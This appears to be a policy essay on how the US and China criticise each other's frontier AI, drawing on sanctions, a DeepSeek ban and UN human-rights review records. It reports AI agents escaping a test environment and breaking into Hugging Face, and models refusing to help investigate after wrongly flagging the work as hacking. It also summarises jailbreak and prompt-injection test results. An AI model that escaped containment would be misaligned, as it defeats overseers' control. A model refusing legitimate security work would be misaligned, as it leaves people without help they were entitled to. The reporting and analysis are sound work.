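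On 19 October the United States went beyond accusations when the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of AI trade secrets from Google. They included Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by the former Google software engineer Linwei Ding, and MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the department said had given Zhisuan seed money. The case against Ding was stronger than the distillation charge, because a jury had convicted him in January. However, Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge later threw out the economic espionage part of the case and sentenced him to a year in prison. Prosecutors are appealing to restore the espionage charges.

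The Commerce Ministry said the next day that China's AI progress had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets. The ministry demanded, according to Global Times' *China urges US to lift sanctions on five Chinese firms*, that Washington reverse the sanctions, and it again threatened countermeasures. The sanctions were the first that the United States had imposed on Chinese entities under its 2023 trade-secrets law. A week after its statement, the ministry published draft rules to protect Chinese trade secrets. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's weekly bulletin, the draft would let the ministry bar foreign companies that infringe Chinese secrets from investing in China or trading with it. The draft may be retaliation, as its timing suggests, but officials had probably prepared it earlier, because ministries seldom write rules in a week.

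### Charges that Chinese AI is unsafe

The most specific American charge about safety came on 30 September 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

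Outsiders can check this charge without trusting the United States, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests. DeepSeek could also fix the problem. But CAISI included a count of how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which made it easier to dismiss the whole evaluation as politics. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He was advising buyers and did not ask DeepSeek to change anything.

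MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove, and stop buying, DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them. The department's main complaint was that DeepSeek sends users' prompts to servers in China and stores them there. It also warned of security holes and of inaccurate, biased or harmful content. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* adds that the department said the models might contain malware. The order covers only DeepSeek, though Steptoe thinks the same reasoning could extend to other Chinese developers. The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already banned DeepSeek from government devices.

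Only the warning about harmful content, and perhaps the one about security holes, concerns the safety of the AI itself. DeepSeek could address those, but it can't do much about Chinese law, which lets the government obtain data that companies hold. An agency that ran DeepSeek's published model on its own computers would presumably send nothing to China, but the order bans that use too.

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 20 October. According to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems*, it accused Washington of using national security as a cover for suppressing competitors. It answered the complaint about data by saying that China had laws on cybersecurity and personal information and that Chinese companies obeyed the laws of the countries where they operated. It did not address the technical findings in detail. It asked the United States to revoke the order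 and to "make good use of" the two countries' new AI dialogue.

The ministry also complained that the order ignored what the two countries' leaders had agreed, as The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports. But Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had signed the order on 24 July, two months before the September summit, so it was not a reaction to the summit or a betrayal of it. The department did not make the order public until 19 October, less than a month after the summit, and that timing was bound to annoy Beijing.

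### What China has said about American AI

Chinese ministries complain most often about American restrictions. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put 80 organisations on its export blacklist. It accused 11 in China and one in Taiwan of developing AI, supercomputers or AI chips for customers with close ties to China's military industry, according to Eurocom's *САЩ наложиха търговски ограничения на десетки предприятия с интерес към Китай* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would not let adversaries use American technology to strengthen their armed forces. When Washington added more Chinese companies that September, China's Commerce Ministry accused it of abusing export controls. The ministry also asked what the United States meant by doing this two days before trade talks began in Spain, according to Global Times' *MOFCOM condemns US putting Chinese firms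 on ‘entity list’* (2025). It urged the United States to correct its "wrongful practices", but Washington did not do so.

The U.S. Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and other technology companies to a list of firms that it says have links to the Chinese military. Baidu called its inclusion baseless. NPR's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China retaliated by banning exports of goods with military uses to 10 American companies and barring its own government bodies from buying the products of 46.

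Washington usually answers complaints about its controls by saying that they protect national security, and it has kept adding to them. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent replied after the summit that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

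China has also criticised American military uses of AI. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for the Defence Ministry, warned that unrestricted military use of AI could let the technology run out of control, and compared the result to the film *The Terminator*. He was in effect asking the United States to keep algorithms from deciding who lives and who dies.

China's response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, came mostly through state media. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents when some of them escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, American models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking, so the company used a Chinese open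 model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Chinese state-run channels promoted Weibo hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model, and the news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had saved the day. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that openness and cooperation could solve global AI risks but blocking technology could not. The rescue story overstates what happened. ChinaTalk cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the investigators' reports and found no evidence that open models provided much defence during the attack. Seven weeks after Global Times ran its story, the American advisory listed Z.ai among the six companies accused of copying.

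Other Chinese coverage was more useful as criticism. *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, described the attack in neutral, technical terms. Zhou Hongwei, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, wanted hard limits on agents' running time, computing power and network access, and stricter disclosure of incidents. An American company could act on requests like these. Most of the state media's criticism contained no specific demand that Washington could accept or refuse.

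On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. All three also released Chinese translations. OpenAI had to answer to an injured company and a worried American public, so it's hard to credit Chinese newspapers with the disclosure. But the translations suggest that the organizations expected Chinese readers to care.

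### The AI dialogue

Trump and Xi announced a channel for AI safety at their Washington summit in late September 2026, but the plan predated that summer's mutual accusations. On 9 September, while rejecting the distillation charges, China's Commerce Ministry said that the two leaders had already agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials from both countries then discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these discussions as candid and constructive.

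The White House called its agreed talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). Chinese officials called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

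Bessent explained the purpose of the new AI dialogue in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They would also set up a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. This is the part of the record most relevant to safe practice, and the two governments would do it together, without either having to admit that its own models were unsafe. But Bessent said only that he expected this, and neither government has said what it would change as a result.

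After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced a firmer commitment, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This comes close to what China's Defence Ministry had asked for in March and could count as an American concession, although American military policy already required human judgement over the use of force. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" military operations, a narrower term that would exclude many drone operations. The announcement rests on Bessent's account. China's summary of the meeting, as The Straits Times reports it, mentioned a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

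The dialogue did not stop the criticism. In the eight weeks after the summit, Washington published the DeepSeek order, imposed the trade-secret sanctions and tightened the chip rules. The dialogue did change one of Beijing's arguments, because its Commerce Ministry could now tell the United States to raise its complaint about DeepSeek there.

None of these exchanges led to any reported change in safety practice. No Chinese ministry or company announced new safeguards or tests after CAISI's evaluation or the DeepSeek order, and no American body said it had changed how it tests or controls AI because of something China said. Companies may have made changes without announcing them, and DeepSeek's later models could be harder to jailbreak. Running CAISI's jailbreak test on each model DeepSeek has released since September 2025 would show whether they are, but even a large improvement would not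 prove that the criticism caused it, because customers also want models that resist attack.

### Replies to Britain and to Australia

If China replies harshly to the United States because the United States is its main rival, it should reply more mildly to other critics. In early November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that China was "highly likely" to use AI often for hacking by 2028, and that it posed the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to the United Kingdom. According to Global Times, Mao Ning replied for China on 4 November that Britain was smearing China without evidence and pouring the "new wine" of suppressing Chinese AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks. She also said that countries should draw up rules on the problem at the United Nations.

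The table compares that reply with five replies to the United States.

| Reply (2026) | Denied the charge | Made a counter-charge | Threatened measures | Offered or asked for talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry on threatened distillation sanctions, 27 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce Ministry on the six named companies, 9 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign Ministry on the six named companies, 9 September | Yes | No | No | Only a general call for cooperation |
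| Commerce Ministry on the DeepSeek order, 20 October | In general terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce Ministry on the trade-secret sanctions, 20 October | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreign Ministry on the British warning, 4 November | Yes | Yes | No | Only at the UN |

The threats all came from China's Commerce Ministry, which deals with sanctions and trade, in response to actual or prospective American sanctions or restrictions. The British agency had only issued a warning, so China had nothing to retaliate against. The fairest comparison is between the two Foreign Ministry replies, because the same spokeswoman gave both. She was sharper with Britain than with the United States. In September a summit with Trump was a few weeks away, which gave China a good reason to be polite to the United States.

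Britain is a formal ally of the United States and is not friendly with China, so the comparison can't show how China would treat a friendly critic. But it is evidence against the idea that China gives the United States a uniquely hostile reply. China's replies seem to have depended at least as much on what the critic threatened to do, which ministry answered and what was on the diplomatic calendar as on who the critic was.

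In October 2026 OpenAI apologised at a hearing of the parliament of Australia, a formal ally of the United States. This is weak evidence that states comply more readily when a friendly state shames them, because the apology came from a company with no defence treaty to protect, not from the American government. Australia also has legal power over what OpenAI does there. Its parliament can call witnesses, and under a 1987 law it can fine a company for contempt or send a person to prison. More importantly, it can write the rules that OpenAI must follow if it wants Australian customers. An apology is an easy way to stay on good terms with parliament, but it does not show that OpenAI has changed its conduct.

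If legal power is the explanation, companies should also give way to regulators in countries that are not their own government's allies. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did so in South Korea, another formal ally of the United States. In February 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found problems with how DeepSeek handled users' data. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to South Korean law and suspended new downloads of its app there. It brought the app back in April with a revised privacy policy. The change concerned privacy and had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

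The Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus responded to American sanctions in a more conciliatory way than the Chinese government did. While the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the trade-secret case, MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan and said it was in talks to have the sanctions lifted. It expected to settle the matter through "candid communication", according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The sanctions could freeze its American assets and restrict its banking, which gave it a reason to negotiate whatever it thought of the accusation.

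## What the research implies for American and Chinese criticism of frontier AI

The United States and China criticised each other publicly long before frontier AI existed. At the Universal Periodic Review, each has sent the other written requests and received formal answers. Those answers are the closest thing to a base rate for how each country responds when the other asks it to change.

### How the two countries have answered each other at the UN

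China accepted one of the 15 American requests in the table. The figures for 2013 and 2018 come from UPR Info (2014) and UPR Info's *Responses to Recommendations* (2019). Those for 2024 come from China's replies, an addendum to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024). (The American total for 2013 is a minimum.)

| China's review | All recommendations | Accepted | American requests | American requests accepted |
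|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 252 | 204 (81%) | 3 | 1 |
| 2018 | 346 | 284 (82%) | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 428 | 290 (68%), and 8 in part | 8 | 0 |

The request China accepted was to protect ethnic minorities "in accordance with China's Constitution and international human rights commitments". China could agree to that without admitting fault, and the promise did not restrain it for long. By the 2018 review, the United States was asking China to free hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions, from camps in Xinjiang. In 2024, China told the United States that six of its eight requests were based on false information.

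The wording of the requests explains much of this. In seven of its eight requests in 2024, the United States told China to end, cease, release or repeal something. On the UN Human Rights Council's full list, China rejected all 39 requests that opened with a demand of this kind and accepted all but two of the more than 100 that opened with "continue".

China accepted mild requests even from countries it was on bad terms with. Indian and Chinese troops had fought a deadly border clash in 2020, but India made requests such as continued efforts on gender equality, and its *Statement by India under Agenda Item 6* (2024) thanked China for accepting all three. China had downgraded relations with Lithuania in 2021 over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius, but it accepted all four of Lithuania's requests. Lithuania asked China to guarantee certain rights, such as Tibetan children's use of their own language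 at school, and China replied that it already did. Australia, by contrast, told China to repeal laws and cease detentions. In DFAT's *Universal Periodic Review of China, Adoption of Outcome Report, Statement by Australia* (2024), Australia complained that China had accepted none of its requests, even though they drew on the findings of independent experts.

Brazil, which is friendlier to China than the United States is, did no better when it made a hard demand. It asked China to stop executing people for non-violent crimes, and China rejected this along with 16 other requests about the death penalty, most of them from European states. But Brazil's was the only one of the 39 hard demands that came from outside Europe, Canada, Australia and the United States, so the list can't show how often friendlier countries succeed with such demands.

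A 2013 comparison comes closer to holding the request constant. Germany, France, Sweden and Belgium asked China to abolish "re-education through labour", a system that let police lock people up for years without trial, or to publish a plan for doing so. China accepted. The United States asked for the same thing but added that China should ratify a treaty on civil and political rights, and China did not accept, even though it had already abolished the system that December. The treaty is the most likely reason, though China would have responded the same way if it simply wanted to concede nothing to the United States.

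American answers follow a similar pattern. In March 2021, in an addendum to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2021), the United States refused 67 of 347 recommendations outright and supported the other 280 at least in part. It promised to judge recommendations by "looking past their rhetoric" to the action proposed, which seems to mean ignoring who made them. Much of what it supported, such as rejoining the Paris Agreement, was already the policy of the new Biden administration. It refused 22 of 33 recommendations about the death penalty, even though Biden wanted to end federal executions. The reply doesn't identify the state behind each recommendation, but Global Times quotes a Chinese diplomat regretting that the United States had turned down most of China's.

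Even when a state agrees to an ally's request, it may not follow through. In 2010 the United States agreed to a French request for studies of racial disparity in death sentences. Five years later, Human Rights Watch (2015) reported that the country had carried out none.

There has been no exchange since January 2025. According to the advocacy group C-Fam, the United States stopped making recommendations to other countries on the day of President Trump's second inauguration. The United States also sent nobody to its own review by the Human Rights Council, due on 7 November 2025. TRT World's *US becomes second country, after Israel, to boycott mandatory rights review* quotes a State Department spokesperson as saying that the United States will "not be lectured" by Council members such as Venezuela, China or Sudan. The Council moved the review to 10 November 2026, and the United States stayed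 away again. dpa-AFX's *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026) reports that the State Department called the Council an "irredeemable body". The Council rescheduled the review for January 2027.

China's representative condemned the first American absence as a "lack of respect" for the process. The European Union said it regretted the decision, according to a United Nations transcript. One Western diplomat told reporters that the absence was a "blessing in disguise for nervous NATO allies", who no longer had to comment on Trump's record. An AI agreement without penalties would face the same problem. If a powerful member skipped its own review, the others could do little except express regret and set another date.

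### What each view predicts

Suppose the United States announces that a Chinese company has released a model with safeguards that anyone can remove, and calls on Beijing to require stronger ones. Or suppose China announces that American laboratories can't contain their AI agents, and calls on Washington to regulate the laboratories' tests.

Terman's theory predicts that the United States and China would each reject the other's criticism of its frontier AI, because each would expect the other to criticize it whether or not it cared about the issue. The theory allows for exceptions, because the two countries trade heavily and have something to lose from a quarrel, especially just before a summit. It also predicts that the United States would listen more to Britain or Japan. It is less useful for predicting whose criticism China would listen to, because China's only treaty ally is North Korea.

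If giving in to a rival looks weak, the American and Chinese governments will each refuse the other's public requests, even those that are easy to meet. They are also likely to fear further demands more than governments criticized over human rights do, because a request about this year's model leads naturally to one about next year's, and the rival may pull ahead while the target complies. But either government is likely to agree to a measure it has just refused if its rival adopts the measure too, or if it can present the measure as its own idea.

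If Snyder is right, criticism will cause anger whenever it sounds like contempt for the nation. Many Chinese people are proud of companies such as DeepSeek, so a sneer from Britain or Japan could cause as much resentment as one from the United States. A dry table of test results should cause much less. Chinese and American scientists who want stronger safeguards would do best to make the case before a foreign government does, because otherwise they can look like its spokesmen.

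On the fourth view, whether criticism brings compliance depends on whether others can check the charge, whether the target has promised anything, and what the critic can withhold. A charge about a model that anyone can download should be more likely to bring compliance than one about an unreleased model. A demand should be more effective still if the critic can withhold access to chips or customers. An ally with weak evidence and no leverage should be no more effective than a rival.

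### Where AI differs from human rights

In a human rights review, a government answers mainly for its own police, courts and laws, but companies are responsible for most of the AI practices that the United States and China criticise. This can make change easier, since a company can repair a safeguard without any minister appearing to give way. For example, DeepSeek changed its privacy policy for South Korea's regulator. But when a government has called a criticism a smear, one of its companies can hardly announce that the criticism was correct. The company may fix the fault quietly, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the criticism worked.

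The norms for frontier AI are also less settled. Critics of torture can cite a treaty that most states have ratified, but no treaty sets how often a model may comply with a malicious request or how long outsiders should have to test it. In Tingley and Tomz's climate experiment, shaming did the most damage when a government had kept part of a numerical pledge, while in Egel's experiment, where the country had promised nothing, it had no effect. Criticism of AI practices will probably stay weak until governments make pledges specific enough that a breach would be clear.

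The facts about frontier AI are often secret. Former prisoners can describe a prison, but few people outside an AI laboratory know how a model behaved in its last month of testing. A foreign government that does know may have learned it by spying, and can't publish its evidence without exposing its source. The accused state has a similar problem, because a full rebuttal would reveal what its models can do. For now, third parties can properly judge only charges about released models.

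Competition gives a country more to lose by complying, whoever asks. In an invented example, a country loses 1 unit in fees and delay if outsiders test its AI before release, and the lower risk of an accident is worth 3 units to it. If its rival doesn't test, the country also loses 5 units by falling behind. It will refuse to test alone, because it would lose 6 units to gain 3, but it will agree if both test, because it would then lose only 1. An ally that wanted it to test alone would have to offer or threaten something worth more than 3 units. A rival that asked for the same thing would seem to want only to get ahead.

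A shared danger makes a rival's criticism easier to believe. China doesn't suffer when an American prison is overcrowded, but it could suffer if American agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks. In the earlier credibility example, the target began with even odds that its rival cared. Suppose it begins at 80 percent instead, because an accident would hurt the rival too. With the same chances of criticism as before, its belief becomes

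(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.82

The target still learns almost nothing about its rival's motives from the criticism, but it was already fairly sure of them. The target's other reasons for refusing remain, since a government can believe both that its rival is sincerely frightened and that it would enjoy taking the lead.

The target should also fear an accident, so it has reason to fix a known fault when the fix is easy, even if no one complains. A rival's finding is therefore most useful when it reveals a fault the target didn't know about, and least useful when the target knew and had already decided to run the risk.

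### The same request from four speakers

At a hypothetical pledge-and-review meeting in 2028, the United States has pledged that outside experts will test its most capable models for dangerous hacking skills before release, and they have tested about half so far. A speaker asks it to extend the tests to every such model and to publish a summary of each result within 90 days. The table shows what each view predicts if the speaker represents China, Britain (a formal ally), Switzerland or an international scientific panel.

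| Speaker | If friendship persuades | If giving in looks weak | If people resist outsiders | If content and leverage decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Refusal | Refusal, perhaps followed by a quiet change | Refusal and public anger | A fair chance if China tests its own models |
| Britain | The best chance | Acceptance if the cost is low | Resistance | A fair chance, since Britain has expert testers |
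| Switzerland | A polite hearing | Acceptance if the cost is low | Resistance | A fair chance on the evidence, but no leverage |
| Scientific panel | Little effect, as there is no tie to protect | The easiest to accept | Less resistance if Americans sit on it | A good chance if its evidence is strong |

The content view probably deserves the most weight in this example, because the United States has kept part of a clear pledge. In the climate experiment, non-allies could shame a government in that position about as effectively as allies could. But many countries criticized the government at once in that experiment, and cutting emissions doesn't reveal a country's hacking abilities. China would therefore have a harder time shaming the United States alone than the experiment suggests.

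Leaving the request to scientists may not prevent defiance. In China's 2024 review, seven countries, including neutral Switzerland, asked China to carry out the recommendations of a report on Xinjiang by the UN's human rights office. China replied to all seven that the report was "completely illegal and void", and pointed out that the Human Rights Council had rejected a draft decision on it. A government that dislikes an expert finding can attack the experts, most easily if it never agreed to their appointment. A review panel would be more likely to have its findings accepted if the states under review had approved its members and methods before the reviews began.

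Percentages from the Universal Periodic Review don't belong in this table. Terman and Voeten's estimates average over nearly 200 countries and mostly concern matters that don't affect the balance of power. Scientific panels don't make recommendations in the review, so it provides no figure for them. China accepted one of 15 American requests, but that rate can't be used as the figure for a rival, because China would probably have rejected most of the other 14 whoever made them.

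The speaker could also change the odds of acceptance by rewording the request. The United States would probably accept "Continue to expand outside testing" from any of the four speakers, and doing so would commit it to very little. Governments use easy acceptances to claim credit. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Strategies for Making China’s 4th UPR Effective in Stopping Atrocity Crimes* reports that a Chinese vice foreign minister cited his country's 284 acceptances as proof that its human rights record enjoyed "wide recognition".

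The totals also depend on who counts. The US government says it supported 260 of the 343 recommendations from its 2015 review "in whole or in part", which is 76 percent. Pew Research Center compared two periods and found that the share of recommendations the United States supported had fallen from 65 percent to 45 percent, while China's share had risen from 40 percent to 73 percent. These percentages are a poor measure of willingness to change, because China's rose sharply in a period when it accepted almost no recommendations from the United States.

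### Choosing a channel

By convention, software security researchers who find a flaw tell the maker privately, wait a fixed time, often 90 days, and then publish. A body that tests AI models could do the same with an American or a Chinese company. The company could fix the flaw without appearing to obey a foreign government, and the deadline would stop the company from hiding it. The deadline would have to be the same for every company, or Beijing and Washington would each see it as another weapon. Some dangers can't wait 90 days, and the direct line the two governments have discussed for serious incidents would suit those better.

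Mutual requests should work better than one-sided ones, because a country that acts alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. For example, an American official could announce that outsiders will test the next American models and publish the results, and invite China to do the same. Test results for released models are a better place to start than limits on training, which are much harder for the other side to observe.

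A technical finding gives the target less to complain about than an accusation does, but the target may still object. At its 2024 review, China urged other countries to stop "politicizing and weaponizing" human rights. In September 2026, its Commerce Ministry said that the United States had politicised distillation, "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua. China can make this complaint about any charge, but it will persuade fewer people if the critic publishes its methods, includes the scores of its own country's models, and leaves out everything that isn't about safety.

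Keeping testing separate from warnings about another country's intentions would also help. When Britain's cyber agency predicted more Chinese hacking with AI, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that the claim would damage Britain's "credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times. Britain may have been right, but if the people who make such predictions also test Chinese models, China has an excuse to dismiss the tests.

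Three international bodies could supply the findings, and each has a different weakness. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on AI risks with help from experts in many countries, including China. It doesn't recommend policies. It can establish that a danger is real, so that later critics don't need to argue the point, but it is the wrong place to accuse a particular government of breaking a promise.

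The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 to inform policy without prescribing it. China often asks for AI rules to come from the UN, so it would find this panel hard to dismiss. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Its current administration won't attend the UN review of the US human rights record, so it is unlikely to defer to the panel.

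The network of AI safety institutes is the only one of the three whose members routinely test models themselves. It began in 2024 with ten members, most of them American allies, and without China. If the network published a damning test of a Chinese model, Beijing could present it as the verdict of a hostile bloc. The institutes could partly avoid this by publishing the test and inviting a Chinese laboratory to run it on models from both countries. If the results matched, readers wouldn't need to trust either side.

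The best state to criticize the United States over frontier AI will often be the wrong one to criticize China. Britain and Japan are good choices for reaching Washington because they have treaty ties, testing institutes and markets that American companies want. Beijing is more likely to listen to countries such as Brazil, Indonesia or Malaysia, which are on reasonable terms with it and could become large users of Chinese models. Both the friendship and leverage views support these choices. The evidence is thin, though, since China turned down Brazil's request on the death penalty as firmly as everyone else's.

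### Criticising a rival that won't comply

Whether to publish a finding that the rival will reject depends on who else can use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company releases a model with a dangerous flaw, and that a private warning gives a 30 percent chance of a repair. Publishing the flaw annoys the company and its government, and the chance falls to 25 percent. But publication also leads 20 percent of users to add safeguards of their own. The expected share of protected users is then

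private warning: 30 percent

publication: 25 + (0.75 × 20) = 40 percent

Publication is better here even though it provokes some backlash. (The sums assume that it doesn't also teach attackers how to exploit the flaw, which is a reason to hold back some details.)

The result reverses if the danger is an unreleased model that might escape from a laboratory. Users can't protect themselves from that, so publication only lowers the chance of a repair from 30 percent to 25. A private warning is then better, unless people in the target country could use the information to press their own government. Human rights critics seldom face this choice in the same form, because publicizing abuses in another country's prisons doesn't help foreign readers protect themselves.

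Withholding criticism can also do harm. Human Rights Watch argues in *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) that letting the United States miss its review without consequences encourages other countries to treat attendance as optional. It wants the UN's human rights chief to brief the Human Rights Council on the United States in March 2027, with American victims and private organisations taking part. AI reviewers could likewise assess an absent country using public evidence, such as tests of its released models. The absent government would probably object, but other governments would learn something, and it could no longer avoid embarrassment by staying away.

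Public criticism can also commit the critic to the standard it sets. If an American official says that nobody should release a powerful model without outside tests, China and American voters can ask whether the next American model had them. Bassan-Nygate's experiments give a reason to hold the critic to its own standard, since Americans who read that their government had condemned another country became slightly more tolerant of torture at home. A critic can make the commitment harder to evade by publishing its own results on the same test and stating exactly what would count as fixing the problem.
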